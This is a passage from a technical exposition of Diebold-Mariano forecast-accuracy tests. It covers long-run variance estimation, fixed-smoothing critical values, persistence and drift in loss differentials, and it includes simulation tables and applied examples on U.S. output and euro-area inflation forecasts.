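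The sum can also be negative. Because the sample autocorrelations sum to −1/2, an estimate that used every lag would be exactly zero, and one that uses a large share of the lags can easily be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often this happens. For six-step-ahead forecasts, the estimate was negative in over 40% of simulated samples of 8 observations and about 20% of samples of 16, but rarely in samples of 64. In simulations matched to a published study of euro-area inflation forecasts, it was negative about 15% of the time with 25 observations at a horizon of eight quarters, and about 33% with 21 observations at twelve quarters.

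Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite. A two-sided test then always rejects, and in the simulations its size at a nominal 10% level reached almost 50%. A one-sided test then rejects only if the average loss differential is positive, which happens about half the time under equal accuracy. If 40% of the estimates are negative, this rule alone makes the one-sided test reject in about 20% of samples.

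Counting a negative variance estimate as a failure to reject is safer, but it reduces power. Harvey and colleagues found a worst two-sided size of about 16% under this rule at a nominal 10%. In their one-sided simulations of a related test, which asks whether combining a second forecast with the first would improve on the first alone, the same rule kept size below 14%.

The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction, published in 1997, deals with a different fault. It multiplies the statistic by a factor below one and replaces the normal critical value with one from Student's t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom:

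$$DM_{HLN} = \sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}\; DM_R .$$

Subtracting the sample mean makes each sample autocovariance slightly too low. For independent observations, the expected shortfall at lag $k$ is $(T-k)/T^2$ times the ordinary variance. The fraction under the square root is one minus the sum of these multipliers, counting lag zero once and each of the $h-1$ later lags twice. The correction shrinks the statistic by about 1% with 40 observations and one-step forecasts, and by 15% with 75 observations and twelve-step forecasts.

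For one-step forecasts with uncorrelated loss differentials, Harvey and colleagues recommend this corrected test. In samples of 8, it had around 15 percentage points more power than the periodogram test described below. However, the correction does not account for autocorrelation beyond lag $h-1$, which is common when a forecast is not optimal.

### What the Bartlett estimate measures

Whitney Newey and Kenneth West's estimator avoids negative values by giving more distant lags less weight. Its weights, known as the Bartlett kernel, decline in a straight line and reach zero at the bandwidth $B$:

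$$\hat\sigma^2_B = \hat\gamma(0) + 2\sum_{k=1}^{B-1}\left(1-\frac kB\right)\hat\gamma(k).$$

Authors differ in how they count. Harvey and colleagues define the bandwidth as the last lag with a positive weight, which is $B-1$ here.

The weights have a concrete meaning. In the variance of a sum of $B$ consecutive observations, the variance $\gamma(0)$ appears $B$ times, and there are $B-k$ pairs of observations that lie $k$ periods apart, each of which counts twice. Dividing by $B$ gives

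$$\frac{1}{B}\,\mathrm{var}(d_{t+1}+\dots+d_{t+B}) = \gamma(0)+2\sum_{k=1}^{B-1}\left(1-\frac kB\right)\gamma(k).$$

The Bartlett estimate targets the variance of a sum of $B$ consecutive observations, divided by $B$. With quarterly data and $B=4$, this is the variance of annual totals of the loss differential, divided by four. The test requires the variance of the total over the whole evaluation period, divided by the number of quarters. The two are equal only if summing over periods longer than a year does not raise the variance per quarter.

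The next table shows how far the target falls short when the autocorrelations decay geometrically. The rejection rates are for the one-sided test with the normal cut-off in a large sample, assuming the estimate equals its target.

| Autocorrelation at lag one | $B=4$: share of long-run variance, rejection rate | $B=9$ | $B=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69%, 9% | 85%, 6% | 93%, 6% |
| 0.8 | 34%, 17% | 57%, 11% | 78%, 7% |
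| 0.9 | 19%, 24% | 36%, 16% | 58%, 10% |

A common rule from Newey and West sets $B$ to $4(T/100)^{2/9}$, rounded up. This gives 4 for 40 observations and only 5 for 200. Lazarus, Lewis, Stock and Watson (2018) recommend $1.3\sqrt T$, rounded up, which gives 9 and 19. Their review of the literature finds that a larger bandwidth can greatly reduce size distortions with only a modest loss of power, provided the critical values change too.

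The critical values have to change because a wide bandwidth makes the variance estimate noisy. A Bartlett estimate is about as noisy as an average of $1.5\,T/B$ independent squared observations, which is fewer than seven for 40 quarters and a bandwidth of 9. The estimate is also too low on average because it uses deviations from the sample mean. The shortfall is roughly a fraction $B/T$, and is about 21% in this case.

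### Critical values that allow for the noise

Conventional theory assumes that $B$ becomes negligible relative to $T$, so that the variance estimate converges and its noise disappears. Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang (2005) instead hold the ratio $b = B/T$ fixed as the sample grows. The estimate then stays random in the limit, and the statistic follows a distribution with fatter tails than the normal. This is the fixed-b approach. The authors published approximations for its critical values. With the Bartlett kernel, the 97.5% quantile, for a two-sided 5% test, is

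$$1.9600 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3,$$

and the 95% quantile, for a one-sided 5% test, is

$$1.6449 + 2.1859\,b + 0.3142\,b^2 - 0.3427\,b^3 .$$

With $T=40$ and $B=9$, $b$ is 0.225 and the critical values are 2.64 and 2.15. Noise and bias in the variance estimate account for nearly all of the rise from 1.645 to 2.15. To allow for the noise, we can use a t distribution with 6.7 degrees of freedom, which has a 95% quantile of about 1.91. Dividing this by the square root of 0.79, to allow for the estimate's 21% shortfall, gives 2.15.

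Other estimators lead to ordinary t tables. The equal-weighted cosine estimator compares the loss differential with slow cosine waves and averages the squared results:

$$\hat\lambda_j = \sqrt{\frac2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\cos\left(\pi j\,\frac{t-1/2}{T}\right), \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{C} = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\hat\lambda_j^2 .$$

Each wave sums to zero over the sample, so subtracting the mean does not change the $\hat\lambda_j$ and leaves no shortfall to correct. In a large sample with short memory, the $\hat\lambda_j$ behave like independent normal draws whose variance is the long-run variance, so the statistic follows a t distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. The usual rule sets $K$ to $0.4\,T^{2/3}$, rounded down, which gives 4 for 40 observations.

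The periodogram estimator, also known as the Daniell estimator, averages the periodogram over the $m$ lowest frequencies:

$$\hat\sigma^2_P = \frac{2\pi}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} I(\lambda_j).$$

Each frequency contributes a sine and a cosine term, so the statistic follows a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With $m = T^{1/3}$, rounded down, 40 observations give $m=3$ and six degrees of freedom, and the estimate uses cycles of 13 quarters or longer. The cosine estimate with $K=4$ uses cycles of 20 quarters or longer, so it allows for more persistent dependence but is noisier.

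Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller's block t-test (2010) splits the evaluation period into $q$ consecutive blocks, averages the loss differential within each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the $q$ block averages with $q-1$ degrees of freedom, so it doesn't require an estimate of the long-run variance. The blocks must be long enough for their averages to be nearly independent. For example, five blocks of eight quarters give four degrees of freedom.

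A variance estimate with few degrees of freedom reduces power. If the candidate's true advantage is 2.5 standard errors, a one-sided 5% test has 80% power when the variance is known. With an unbiased variance estimate, power falls to about 71% at six degrees of freedom and about 66% at four.

### Seven tests on the same 40 quarters

Shin and Schor, who wrote the ForeComp package, apply all of these tests to one series. The candidate is the current-quarter forecast of U.S. output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the benchmark is a no-change forecast. The loss is squared error, and the evaluation period runs from 2007 to 2016. They report two-sided decisions at 5%. The one-sided decisions below are recomputed from their statistics.

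| Variance estimate | Statistic | Two-sided 5% critical value | Rejects? | One-sided 5% critical value | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, no lags | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes | 1.645 | Yes |
| Same, with Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes | 1.68 | Yes |
| Bartlett, $B=4$, normal critical values | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes | 1.645 | Yes |
| Bartlett, $B=9$, fixed-b critical values | 2.26 | 2.64 | No | 2.15 | Yes |
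| Cosine, $K=4$ | 1.83 | 2.78 | No | 2.13 | No |
| Periodogram, $m=3$ | 1.98 | 2.45 | No | 1.94 | Yes |
| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No | 2.13 | Yes |

In the two-sided comparison, the standard tests reject and the fixed-smoothing and block tests do not. Shin and Schor think this suggests that size distortion may have produced the standard rejections, and recommend favouring the fixed-smoothing results. In the one-sided comparison, only the cosine test fails to reject, with a p-value of 0.07. The periodogram and block statistics pass their critical values by only 0.04 and 0.02, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.049, while the rectangular estimate gives a p-value of 0.003. The evidence in these 40 quarters is borderline.

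The fixed-smoothing tests lead to different decisions, but their variance estimates are similar. Comparing their statistics with 2.79, the statistic based on the ordinary variance, gives the ratio of long-run to ordinary variance. This ratio is 2.0 for the periodogram, 2.3 for the cosine estimate, and 1.5 for the Bartlett estimate with $B=9$, or 1.9 after allowing for its downward bias. So the loss differential is autocorrelated, and the rectangular test's p-value of 0.003 overstates the evidence.

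Over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the periodogram statistic for the same comparison is 5.21, which favours the survey. Low power is therefore at least as likely as a false alarm by the standard tests to explain why the two-sided test does not reject in the last 40 quarters, although the survey's advantage may also have shrunk.

The same package reproduces a larger set of comparisons that Coroneo and Iacone published in 2020, with a random walk as the benchmark. There are four U.S. variables, five horizons and three separate decades, which makes 60 comparisons with 40 quarters each. The tables mark two-sided significance at 10%, and for a positive statistic this is the same as a one-sided rejection at 5%. Counting the results gives these one-sided totals:

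- The rectangular estimate with the normal cut-off finds the survey better in 36 of the 60 comparisons.
- The Bartlett estimate with $B=6$ and fixed-b critical values does so in 27.
- The periodogram estimate with $m=3$ does so in 21.

The 60 comparisons overlap, so they are not independent evidence, and no one knows how many of the rejections are correct. They do show that the choice of variance estimate often determines whether a one-sided test rejects in samples of this length. For example, for the current-quarter unemployment forecasts for 2007 to 2016, the statistic is 2.83 with the rectangular estimate, 1.81 with the Bartlett estimate and 1.57 with the periodogram estimate, and only the rectangular test rejects.

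These marks also agree with the one-sided fixed-b formula. With $T=40$ and $B=6$, the formula gives a critical value of 1.98, and the tables mark a statistic of 2.01 but not one of 1.93.

To get a one-sided decision at 5% from ForeComp, the user can set the significance level to 0.10 and also require a positive statistic.

### Simulated size and power

Shin and Schor simulated most of these tests, but not the periodogram test, in McCracken's rolling-window design, where the loss differential is autocorrelated over many more lags than the forecast horizon implies. The table gives two-sided rejection rates under equal accuracy at a nominal 5% level, averaged over rolling windows of 25 to 175 observations. Each setting has 75 evaluation observations and 5,000 replications.

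| Test | $h=1$ | $h=3$ | $h=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, normal critical values | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Bartlett, $B=4$, normal critical values | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Bartlett, $B=12$, normal critical values | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Bartlett, $B=12$, fixed-b critical values | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Cosine, $K=7$ | 5.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
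| Five blocks | 5.5% | 4.7% | 4.5% |

The two rows with $B=12$ use the same statistic and differ only in the critical value. With the normal critical value, the test is worse at short horizons with the wider bandwidth than with the narrow one. The fixed-b critical value brings the size back to about 5%.

If the statistic's distribution is symmetric, the rectangular test at twelve steps ahead has a one-sided size of 8% at a nominal 2.5%. The size distortion is larger in shorter samples. With 25 observations at the same horizon, the two-sided rejection rate is about 35% for the rectangular test and about 8% for the fixed-b test.

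The fixed-smoothing tests are not exact in long samples either. In a second design, where the loss differential is correlated only up to lag $h-1$, the fixed-b test rejected 6.8% of the time with 1,000 one-step forecasts, and the five-block test rejected 9.6%.

Shin and Schor also compared power after giving every test a simulated critical value that makes its size exactly 5%. With 1,000 one-step forecasts, power was 75% for the rectangular test, 81% for the Bartlett test with the wide bandwidth, 81% for the cosine test and 57% for five blocks. They conclude that improving size does not meaningfully reduce power. At 75 observations, though, none of the tests had power above 13%, so their simulations provide little evidence about any loss of power in short samples.

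The simulations by Coroneo and Iacone are more informative on this point, and they show a clear loss of power from using a larger bandwidth or fewer frequencies. With 50 observations and a loss differential that has no autocorrelation, two-sided power was 89% for a Bartlett estimate with $B=2$, 82% with $B=7$, and 65% with $B=50$, the full sample length. The periodogram test had 73% power with three frequencies and 36% with one. All of these tests used fixed-smoothing critical values and had a size of about 5%, so the differences in power come from noise in the variance estimate.

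### Near a unit root

Fixed-smoothing critical values correct for noise in the variance estimate. They do not correct for a bandwidth that is too short for the dependence, and in a short sample even the widest bandwidth may be too short. To study this, Coroneo and Iacone write the loss differential as $d_t = \mu + y_t$, where

$$y_t = \rho_T\, y_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad \rho_T = e^{c/T}, \quad c \le 0,$$

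and $u_t$ has short memory. The number $c$ measures persistence relative to the length of the sample. An autocorrelation of 0.9 corresponds to $c=-5$ with 50 observations and to $c=-105$ with 1,000. At $c=0$ the series has a unit root.

Their limits involve a continuous-time random path $J(r)$, with $r$ running from 0 to 1, that describes how $y_t$ wanders over the evaluation period. Write $\bar J$ for its average. If the bandwidth becomes negligible relative to the sample, then

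$$\sqrt{\frac BT}\;DM \;\to\; \frac{\bar J}{\sqrt{\int_0^1 \left(J(r)^2-\bar J^2\right)dr}} .$$

The right-hand side is a random variable that does not grow with $T$, so $|DM|$ grows like $\sqrt{T/B}$ and eventually exceeds any fixed critical value. If the bandwidth is instead a fixed share $b$ of the sample, $DM$ converges to $\bar J$ divided by a different function of the same path. This ratio has much fatter tails than the fixed-b distribution, so the test still rejects too often, but its rejection rate converges to a limit below 100%.

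Neither limit contains $\mu$, because when the series is this persistent, the random variation in the sample mean grows like $\sqrt T$ and becomes much larger than any fixed difference in accuracy. More data does not help as long as persistence grows in step with the sample size.

Reversing the sign of every shock reverses the sign of $\bar J$ and leaves the denominator unchanged, so the limiting distributions of the statistic are symmetric around zero. The one-sided rejection rate is therefore half the two-sided rate at the same cut-off, and it approaches 50% when the bandwidth is small. Because $\mu$ drops out of the limits, the same 50% applies to a candidate that is worse than the benchmark by any fixed amount, so the one-sided test loses its usual extra protection against worse candidates.

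Between these extremes and ordinary short memory, Coroneo and Iacone let $\rho_T$ approach one more slowly than $1/T$. The normal limit for the periodogram test then holds only if the number of frequencies $m$ is small compared with $T(1-\rho)$. With 50 observations, $T(1-\rho)$ is 5 for $\rho=0.9$ and 0.5 for $\rho=0.99$, so in the second case even one frequency is too many. The Bartlett identity leads to a similar condition. If $B$ is short compared with $1/(1-\rho)$, observations within a stretch of $B$ periods are nearly identical, and the estimate is too small by a factor of about $2/(B(1-\rho))$. For $\rho=0.95$ and $B=4$, that factor is about ten.

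Their simulations show how quickly this matters in samples of 50 and 100. The outcome is

$$y_t = \alpha + x_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where the predictor $x_t$ is a first-order autoregression with coefficient $\phi$ and the shocks are independent standard normal variables. The benchmark always forecasts the mean $\alpha$. The candidate uses the predictor but leaves out the constant, so it forecasts $x_{t-1}$. With the benchmark's loss first, the loss differential is

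$$d_t = x_{t-1}^2 - \alpha^2 + 2u_t\,(x_{t-1}-\alpha).$$

The two forecasts are equally accurate when $\alpha^2$ equals the variance of $x_t$, and the candidate is better when $\alpha^2$ is smaller. The table shows two-sided rejection rates at a nominal 5% level, with fixed-smoothing critical values, 50 observations and 10,000 replications. "Size" is the rejection rate when the forecasts are equally accurate, and "power" is the rate when the candidate is better by 1.

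| Predictor's autocorrelation $\phi$ | Bartlett, $B=2$: size | Power | Bartlett, $B=7$: size | Power | Periodogram, $m=1$: size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 88.5% | 5.2% | 81.7% | 5.0% | 35.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 58.3% | 5.6% | 48.2% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| 0.75 | 13.4% | 24.4% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 35.3% | 30.9% | 22.9% | 15.7% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 82.7% | 82.6% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 42.0% | 41.3% |

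With the smallest bandwidth, the test's size is 5.5% when the predictor's autocorrelation $\phi$ is 0, 35.3% when it is 0.9, and 82.7% when it is 0.99. Power falls to a low of 20.8% at $\phi = 0.8$ and then rises. The rise is spurious, because by $\phi = 0.99$ the test rejects equally often whether or not the candidate is better.

Power falls because the long-run variance of $x_{t-1}^2$ grows quickly with $\phi$. The advantage of 1 is about 2.9 standard errors at $\phi=0$ but only 0.3 at $\phi=0.9$. No variance estimate can recover the lost power, and a better one only prevents rejections caused by error in the estimate.

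The loss differential looks only moderately autocorrelated in these cases. At $\phi=0.9$ its lag-one autocorrelation is only 0.46, because the term with $u_t$ adds independent noise to the persistent component, but its long-run variance is almost six times its ordinary variance. An AR(1) process with the same lag-one autocorrelation would have a ratio of 2.7.

Doubling the sample from 50 to 100 observations lowers the size only from 22.9% to 18.0% when $\phi=0.9$ and the bandwidth is $\sqrt T$. Rules that choose the bandwidth from the data would avoid the worst cases, because they give longer bandwidths for more persistent series, but Coroneo and Iacone say they would not solve the problem.

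At $\phi=0.9$, both Bartlett tests reject more often when the forecasts are equally accurate than when the candidate is better. This is probably because the loss differential contains the square of a persistent variable. When the predictor happens to stay near zero in a sample, both $\bar d$ and its estimated variance are low, which produces a large negative statistic. Many of the false rejections would then favour the benchmark, and giving the candidate a true advantage removes some of them.

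Halving the two-sided rate of 35.3% gives about 18% for a one-sided test at a nominal 2.5%. This assumes a symmetric distribution, which is true of the limiting distributions but probably not of these simulated samples. If the explanation above is right, the one-sided rate is below 18% for this candidate, and above 18% if the user swaps the roles and tests whether the constant forecast is better.

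### Why a poor benchmark can be hard to beat

In the euro-area inflation comparison introduced earlier, the candidate is a first-order autoregression re-estimated over a rolling ten-year window, and the evaluation period is the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. The benchmarks are the constant 2% and a ten-year rolling average of inflation. One quarter ahead, the mean squared error is 0.135 for the autoregression, 0.970 for the rolling average and 1.418 for the constant, which is about ten times the autoregression's.

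The autoregression's one-quarter losses have almost no autocorrelation (−0.09 at lag one), while the constant forecast's losses and the loss differential both have an autocorrelation of 0.86. All of the persistence therefore comes from the constant forecast, which is the benchmark, and it inflates the denominator of the statistic. Coroneo and Iacone distrust tests that use periodogram estimates with 6 and 12 frequencies in this setting, because the dependence makes them reject too often, and they advise caution with three. With one or two frequencies, the two-sided test never rejects at 5%.

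The one-sided test gives a somewhat better result. The table compares their statistics for the periodogram test with the one-sided 5% critical values.

| Frequencies $m$ | One-sided critical value | 2% benchmark, one quarter ahead | 2% benchmark, two quarters | Rolling average, one quarter | Rolling average, two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 3.52 | 2.83 | 1.88 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.74 | 1.40 |
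| 3 | 1.94 | 2.56 | 2.24 | 2.09 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 1.78 | 3.24 | 2.89 | 2.75 | 2.21 |
| 12 | 1.71 | 4.15 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 2.94 |

One quarter ahead, the autoregression significantly beats the constant forecast at every bandwidth, though only narrowly with two frequencies. Two quarters ahead, it does not significantly beat the constant forecast with one or two frequencies, even though its mean squared error is 0.35 and the constant forecast's is 1.42. It also does not significantly beat the rolling average with one or two frequencies at either horizon.

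Coroneo and Iacone warn that a poor benchmark may be harder to beat than one nearly as good as the forecast. The example supports only part of this warning. The constant 2% is the worse of the two benchmarks, yet the statistics against it are larger than those against the rolling average in every cell of the table. The example does show the mechanism behind the warning, since a large and obvious advantage yields only a modest statistic.

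The ranking could reverse. Suppose a benchmark's average loss were only 0.10 above the autoregression's, and the loss differentials were independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 44 quarters, the statistic would be $0.10\times\sqrt{44}/0.2 = 3.3$. The periodogram test with three frequencies gives a smaller statistic, 2.56, against the constant forecast, even though that forecast's average loss is 1.28 above the autoregression's.

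The penalty for persistence is arguably sensible. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) treats the loss differential as a series of returns and the Diebold-Mariano statistic as a risk-adjusted average. On this view, a forecast whose gains come in clusters is less dependable than one with the same average gain spread evenly, and a long run of failures harms an institution more than scattered ones. This can justify a lower score for a candidate that fails for years at a time. The argument fits the inflation example less well, because there the clusters came from the benchmark's failures while the candidate's losses stayed small.

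When the benchmark is this persistent, a user with 44 observations has few good options. A periodogram test with one or two frequencies limits false rejections, but it can miss large advantages. Variance estimators that allow for long memory need far longer series, and Coroneo and Iacone note that bootstrap methods are also reliable only if the dependence is not too strong relative to the sample size. The persistence may also come from a mean that moves over time, which inflates the variance estimate in a similar way but calls for a different remedy. If the user can still choose the benchmark, one that adapts to recent data usually makes the loss differential less persistent, and it is also harder to beat.

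## Breaks and drift in relative accuracy

So far the expected loss differential has been a constant, $\mu$, but in many comparisons it changes over time. Let $\mu_t$ be its value at date $t$ and $\bar\mu$ the average of $\mu_t$ over the evaluation period.

The mean loss differential $\mu_t$ can change even if neither forecasting method does. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, the benchmark's error variance rises from 1 to 2 halfway through the period, and the candidate's stays at 1.5. Under squared loss, $\mu_t$ then steps from −0.5 to 0.5 and averages zero over the period. Harvey and colleagues point out that changing error variances easily produce a changing mean. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, adds that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance. She therefore recommends examining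 the forecast losses instead of testing the coefficients for breaks.

### What "equally accurate" means when the mean moves

The strictest claim about the mean is equal accuracy at every date, $\mu_t = 0$ for all $t$. This is the null of Giacomini and White's unconditional test, which uses the Diebold-Mariano statistic, and of the tests in Giacomini and Rossi (2010), *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*. Giacomini and White's alternative is a nonzero average difference, while Giacomini and Rossi's is a difference at one or more dates. If a candidate is behind by 0.5 for half the period and ahead by 0.5 for the other half, both of Giacomini and White's hypotheses are false, because accuracy was never equal but the average difference is zero.

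Harvey and colleagues address this gap by testing the null of equal average accuracy, $\bar\mu = 0$, which allows $\mu_t$ to vary. This null concerns only the evaluation period, so two forecasts that are equally accurate on average over one period may not be over another.

Giacomini and White's conditional null is that the expected loss differential is zero given everything known beforehand. A loss differential with a constant mean of zero and positive first-order autocorrelation violates this null, because a candidate that has just done well is likely to do well again. A one-sided version uses a variable $h_t$ that is never negative and is known before date $t$, such as 1 if unemployment has been rising and 0 otherwise. If the candidate is never expected to do better given the past, the mean of $h_t d_t$ cannot be positive. A significantly positive mean therefore shows that the candidate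 does better in circumstances the user can recognise in advance.

A conditional test can reject equal accuracy without showing which forecast is better. Zhu and Timmermann use the midpoint condition described earlier to test whether anything known beforehand predicts the outcome's deviation from the average of the two forecasts. They compare a constant with a fourth-order autoregression for monthly U.S. inflation. With the previous deviation as $h_t$, their statistic is 4.56, compared with 1.45 for the test on the loss differential. The larger statistic is strong evidence against the conditional null, but it only shows that the average of the two forecasts has predictable errors.

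Harvey and colleagues also discuss a working paper by Richter and Smetanina (2020), who divide each $\mu_t$ by the standard deviation of $d_t$ before averaging. Suppose the candidate is ahead by 1 in a calm half of the sample, where $d_t$ has standard deviation 1, and behind by 1 in a turbulent half, where it has standard deviation 4. The plain average is zero, but the scaled average is $(1 - 0.25)/2 = 0.375$ in the candidate's favour. A user whose harm from forecast errors is proportional to the loss needs the plain average.

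| Null hypothesis | Suitable test | What a one-sided rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy at every date | Rolling-window test, such as Giacomini and Rossi's | The candidate was better during at least one stretch |
| Equal average accuracy | Diebold-Mariano statistic with a variance estimate that allows for drift | The candidate was better on average over this period |
| Equal accuracy given past information | Test of the mean of $h_t d_t$, with $h_t \ge 0$ | The candidate is better in circumstances recognisable in advance |

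The conditional null implies equal accuracy at every date, which implies equal average accuracy (the average null). Evidence against the average null is therefore evidence against all three, but evidence against either of the other two need not be evidence against the average null. Someone who must justify replacing a benchmark because of its total loss over a period needs to test the average null.

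### Why the ordinary test rejects too rarely

Write the loss differential as $d_t = \mu_t + v_t$, where $v_t$ is short-memory noise with long-run variance $\sigma^2$. The numerator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic causes no trouble. If the path of $\mu_t$ is fixed, the only randomness in $\bar d$ comes from $v_t$, and its variance is about $\sigma^2/T$ as usual. The denominator goes wrong as follows:

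1. The HAC estimate subtracts the full-sample average $\bar d$ from every observation, which leaves roughly $(\mu_t - \bar\mu) + v_t$.
2. If the mean moves slowly, $\mu_t - \bar\mu$ has the same sign and size for neighbouring observations. Every sample autocovariance at a short lag therefore rises by about $V$, the average of $(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2$ over the period.
3. The Bartlett weights, with each autocovariance after lag zero counted twice, add up to exactly $B$.

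Adding these up gives

$$\hat\sigma^2_B \approx \sigma^2 + B\,V.$$

Harvey and colleagues prove that the drift term also grows in proportion to the bandwidth for other kernels. Each extra lag makes the estimate larger because the drift's contribution does not die out at long lags.

If a loss differential has 150 independent observations with unit variance, and its mean is −0.5 for the first 75 and 0.5 for the rest, the two forecasts are equally accurate on average. Here $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $V = 0.25$, so with a Bartlett bandwidth of 8 the long-run variance estimate is near $1 + 8\times 0.25 = 3$. The statistic then has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt3$, which puts the critical value of 1.645 about 2.85 standard deviations above zero. The one-sided test therefore has a size of about 0.2% instead of 5%.

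The next table applies the same approximation to several bandwidths. The last column shifts the whole path up by 0.2, so the mean steps from −0.3 to 0.7 and the candidate is better on average.

| Variance used | Approximate value | One-sided size, nominal 5% | One-sided power, average advantage 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True long-run variance | 1 | 5% | 79% |
| Ordinary variance ($B=1$) | 1.25 | 3.3% | 73% |
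| Bartlett, $B=4$ | 2 | 1.0% | 55% |
| Bartlett, $B=8$ | 3 | 0.2% | 34% |
| Bartlett, $B=16$ | 5 | 0.01% | 11% |

The $1.3\sqrt T$ rule gives a bandwidth of 16 here. A wider bandwidth controls the size of the test under autocorrelation, but it greatly reduces power under drift. Fixed-smoothing critical values are larger, so the test rejects even less often with them.

The other estimators from the previous section have the same weakness. The equal-weighted cosine estimate with its usual 11 terms is about 4.3 in this example, because a step in the mean resembles the slowest cosine wave. For the block t-test with five blocks of 30, the expected block averages are −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The sample variance of the block averages is about 0.28, compared with 0.03 from noise alone, so the t-statistic is nearly three times too small.

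Drift makes the ordinary test too cautious, so a rejection is still credible if the autocorrelation is otherwise accounted for. A failure to reject may be due entirely to the drift.

### The large-sample results

Harvey and colleagues prove three results about the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test when the mean loss differential changes over time. They assume that the mean follows a bounded path that is smooth apart from a finite number of jumps, that dependence between distant observations fades fast enough, and that the bandwidth grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

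- The two-sided rejection rate tends to zero under equal average accuracy. The one-sided rate must do the same, because it can't exceed the two-sided rate at the same cut-off.
- The rejection rate tends to 100% for any fixed average advantage, because $\sqrt T$ eventually outgrows $\sqrt B$.
- The smallest average advantage that the test can detect shrinks like $\sqrt{B/T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$. If the bandwidth grows like $T^{1/3}$, a sample 100 times as long lets the ordinary test find an advantage 4.6 times smaller. With a constant mean, the advantage could be 10 times smaller.

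The last result implies that when the average advantage shrinks like $\sqrt{B/T}$, the statistic converges to a constant, because the drift term dominates the denominator and the noise in the numerator becomes negligible. The test's rejection probability then tends to one if that constant exceeds the critical value and to zero if it falls below.

The same mechanism can limit power when the advantage is large. In one of their simulations, the candidate is better by $\gamma$ for about three-quarters of the period and worse by $\gamma$ for the rest, so its average advantage is $0.5\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ increases the numerator and the square root of $V$ in the same proportion, so with 75 observations and their bandwidth, the statistic levels off at about 2. The ordinary test's two-sided power in this design barely rose above the nominal 5% and was not monotonic in $\gamma$.

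### Subtracting a local average

Harvey and colleagues keep the numerator and change the denominator. Instead of subtracting $\bar d$ from every observation, they subtract a weighted average of nearby observations,

$$\hat m_t = \frac{\sum_{s} K\!\left(\frac{s-t}{Th}\right) d_s}{\sum_{s} K\!\left(\frac{s-t}{Th}\right)},$$

where $K$ is a normal density. They then compute the HAC estimate from $d_t - \hat m_t$. The method has two bandwidths. The first, $h = 0.25\,T^{-2/5}$, sets how local the average is. The second, $B = 1.5\,T^{1/3}$, sets how many autocovariances the HAC estimate uses, and they pair it with the quadratic spectral kernel, a smooth alternative to the Bartlett weights. With 150 observations, the normal weights have a standard deviation of about 5 observations and $B$ is about 8.

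They prove that this estimate converges to the true $\sigma^2$ whether or not the mean moves. The modified statistic is then standard normal under equal average accuracy, and it has the same power against small advantages as the ordinary test under a constant mean.

In their simulations, the mean moves smoothly from $-a$ to $a$ and averages zero. The table gives two-sided rejection rates at a nominal 5% level with 150 observations and 50,000 replications. In the autocorrelated case, the noise has a long-run variance of 9.

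| Drift $a$ | Independent noise: ordinary test | Modified test | Autocorrelated noise: ordinary test | Modified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 3.7% | 7.4% |

These rejections fall equally on both sides, because reversing the sign of every observation is equivalent to reversing the mean path in time. The one-sided rejection rate at a nominal 2.5% is therefore half of each figure. With independent noise and the largest drift, it is 0.05% for the ordinary test and 2.5% for the modified one. When the noise has a long-run variance of 9, the same drift is small relative to the noise and affects the ordinary test much less. With a constant mean, the modified test had nearly the same power as the ordinary one.

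The modified test needs its own critical values. A local average over so few observations removes the drift, but it also removes much of the slow variation in the noise, which the variance estimate depends on. The two kernels imply that, when the noise is independent and $T=150$, the modified estimate is on average only about a fifth of the true long-run variance. The usual 5% critical value of 1.645 would then give a one-sided size of over 20%, so the cut-off has to be about 3.7 or higher.

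Harvey and colleagues deal with this by simulating critical values from independent normal data with the same $T$, kernels and bandwidths. Their theory requires the ratio $B/(Th)$ to become small, but at 150 observations $Th$ is about 5 and the ratio is 1.6. Under their rules, the ratio would need more than four million observations to fall to 0.1.

Local demeaning handles drift partly by giving up protection against slow noise. The simulated critical values assume independent noise, so they are too small when the noise is positively autocorrelated. The same kernel calculation gives a two-sided size of 7.6% for the autocorrelated case in the table, close to the simulated 7.4%. For a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.8 and a constant mean, which is more persistent than any simulated case, it gives a one-sided size of about 16% for the modified test and 9% for the ordinary test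 with the same bandwidth.

### Is the slow movement drift or noise?

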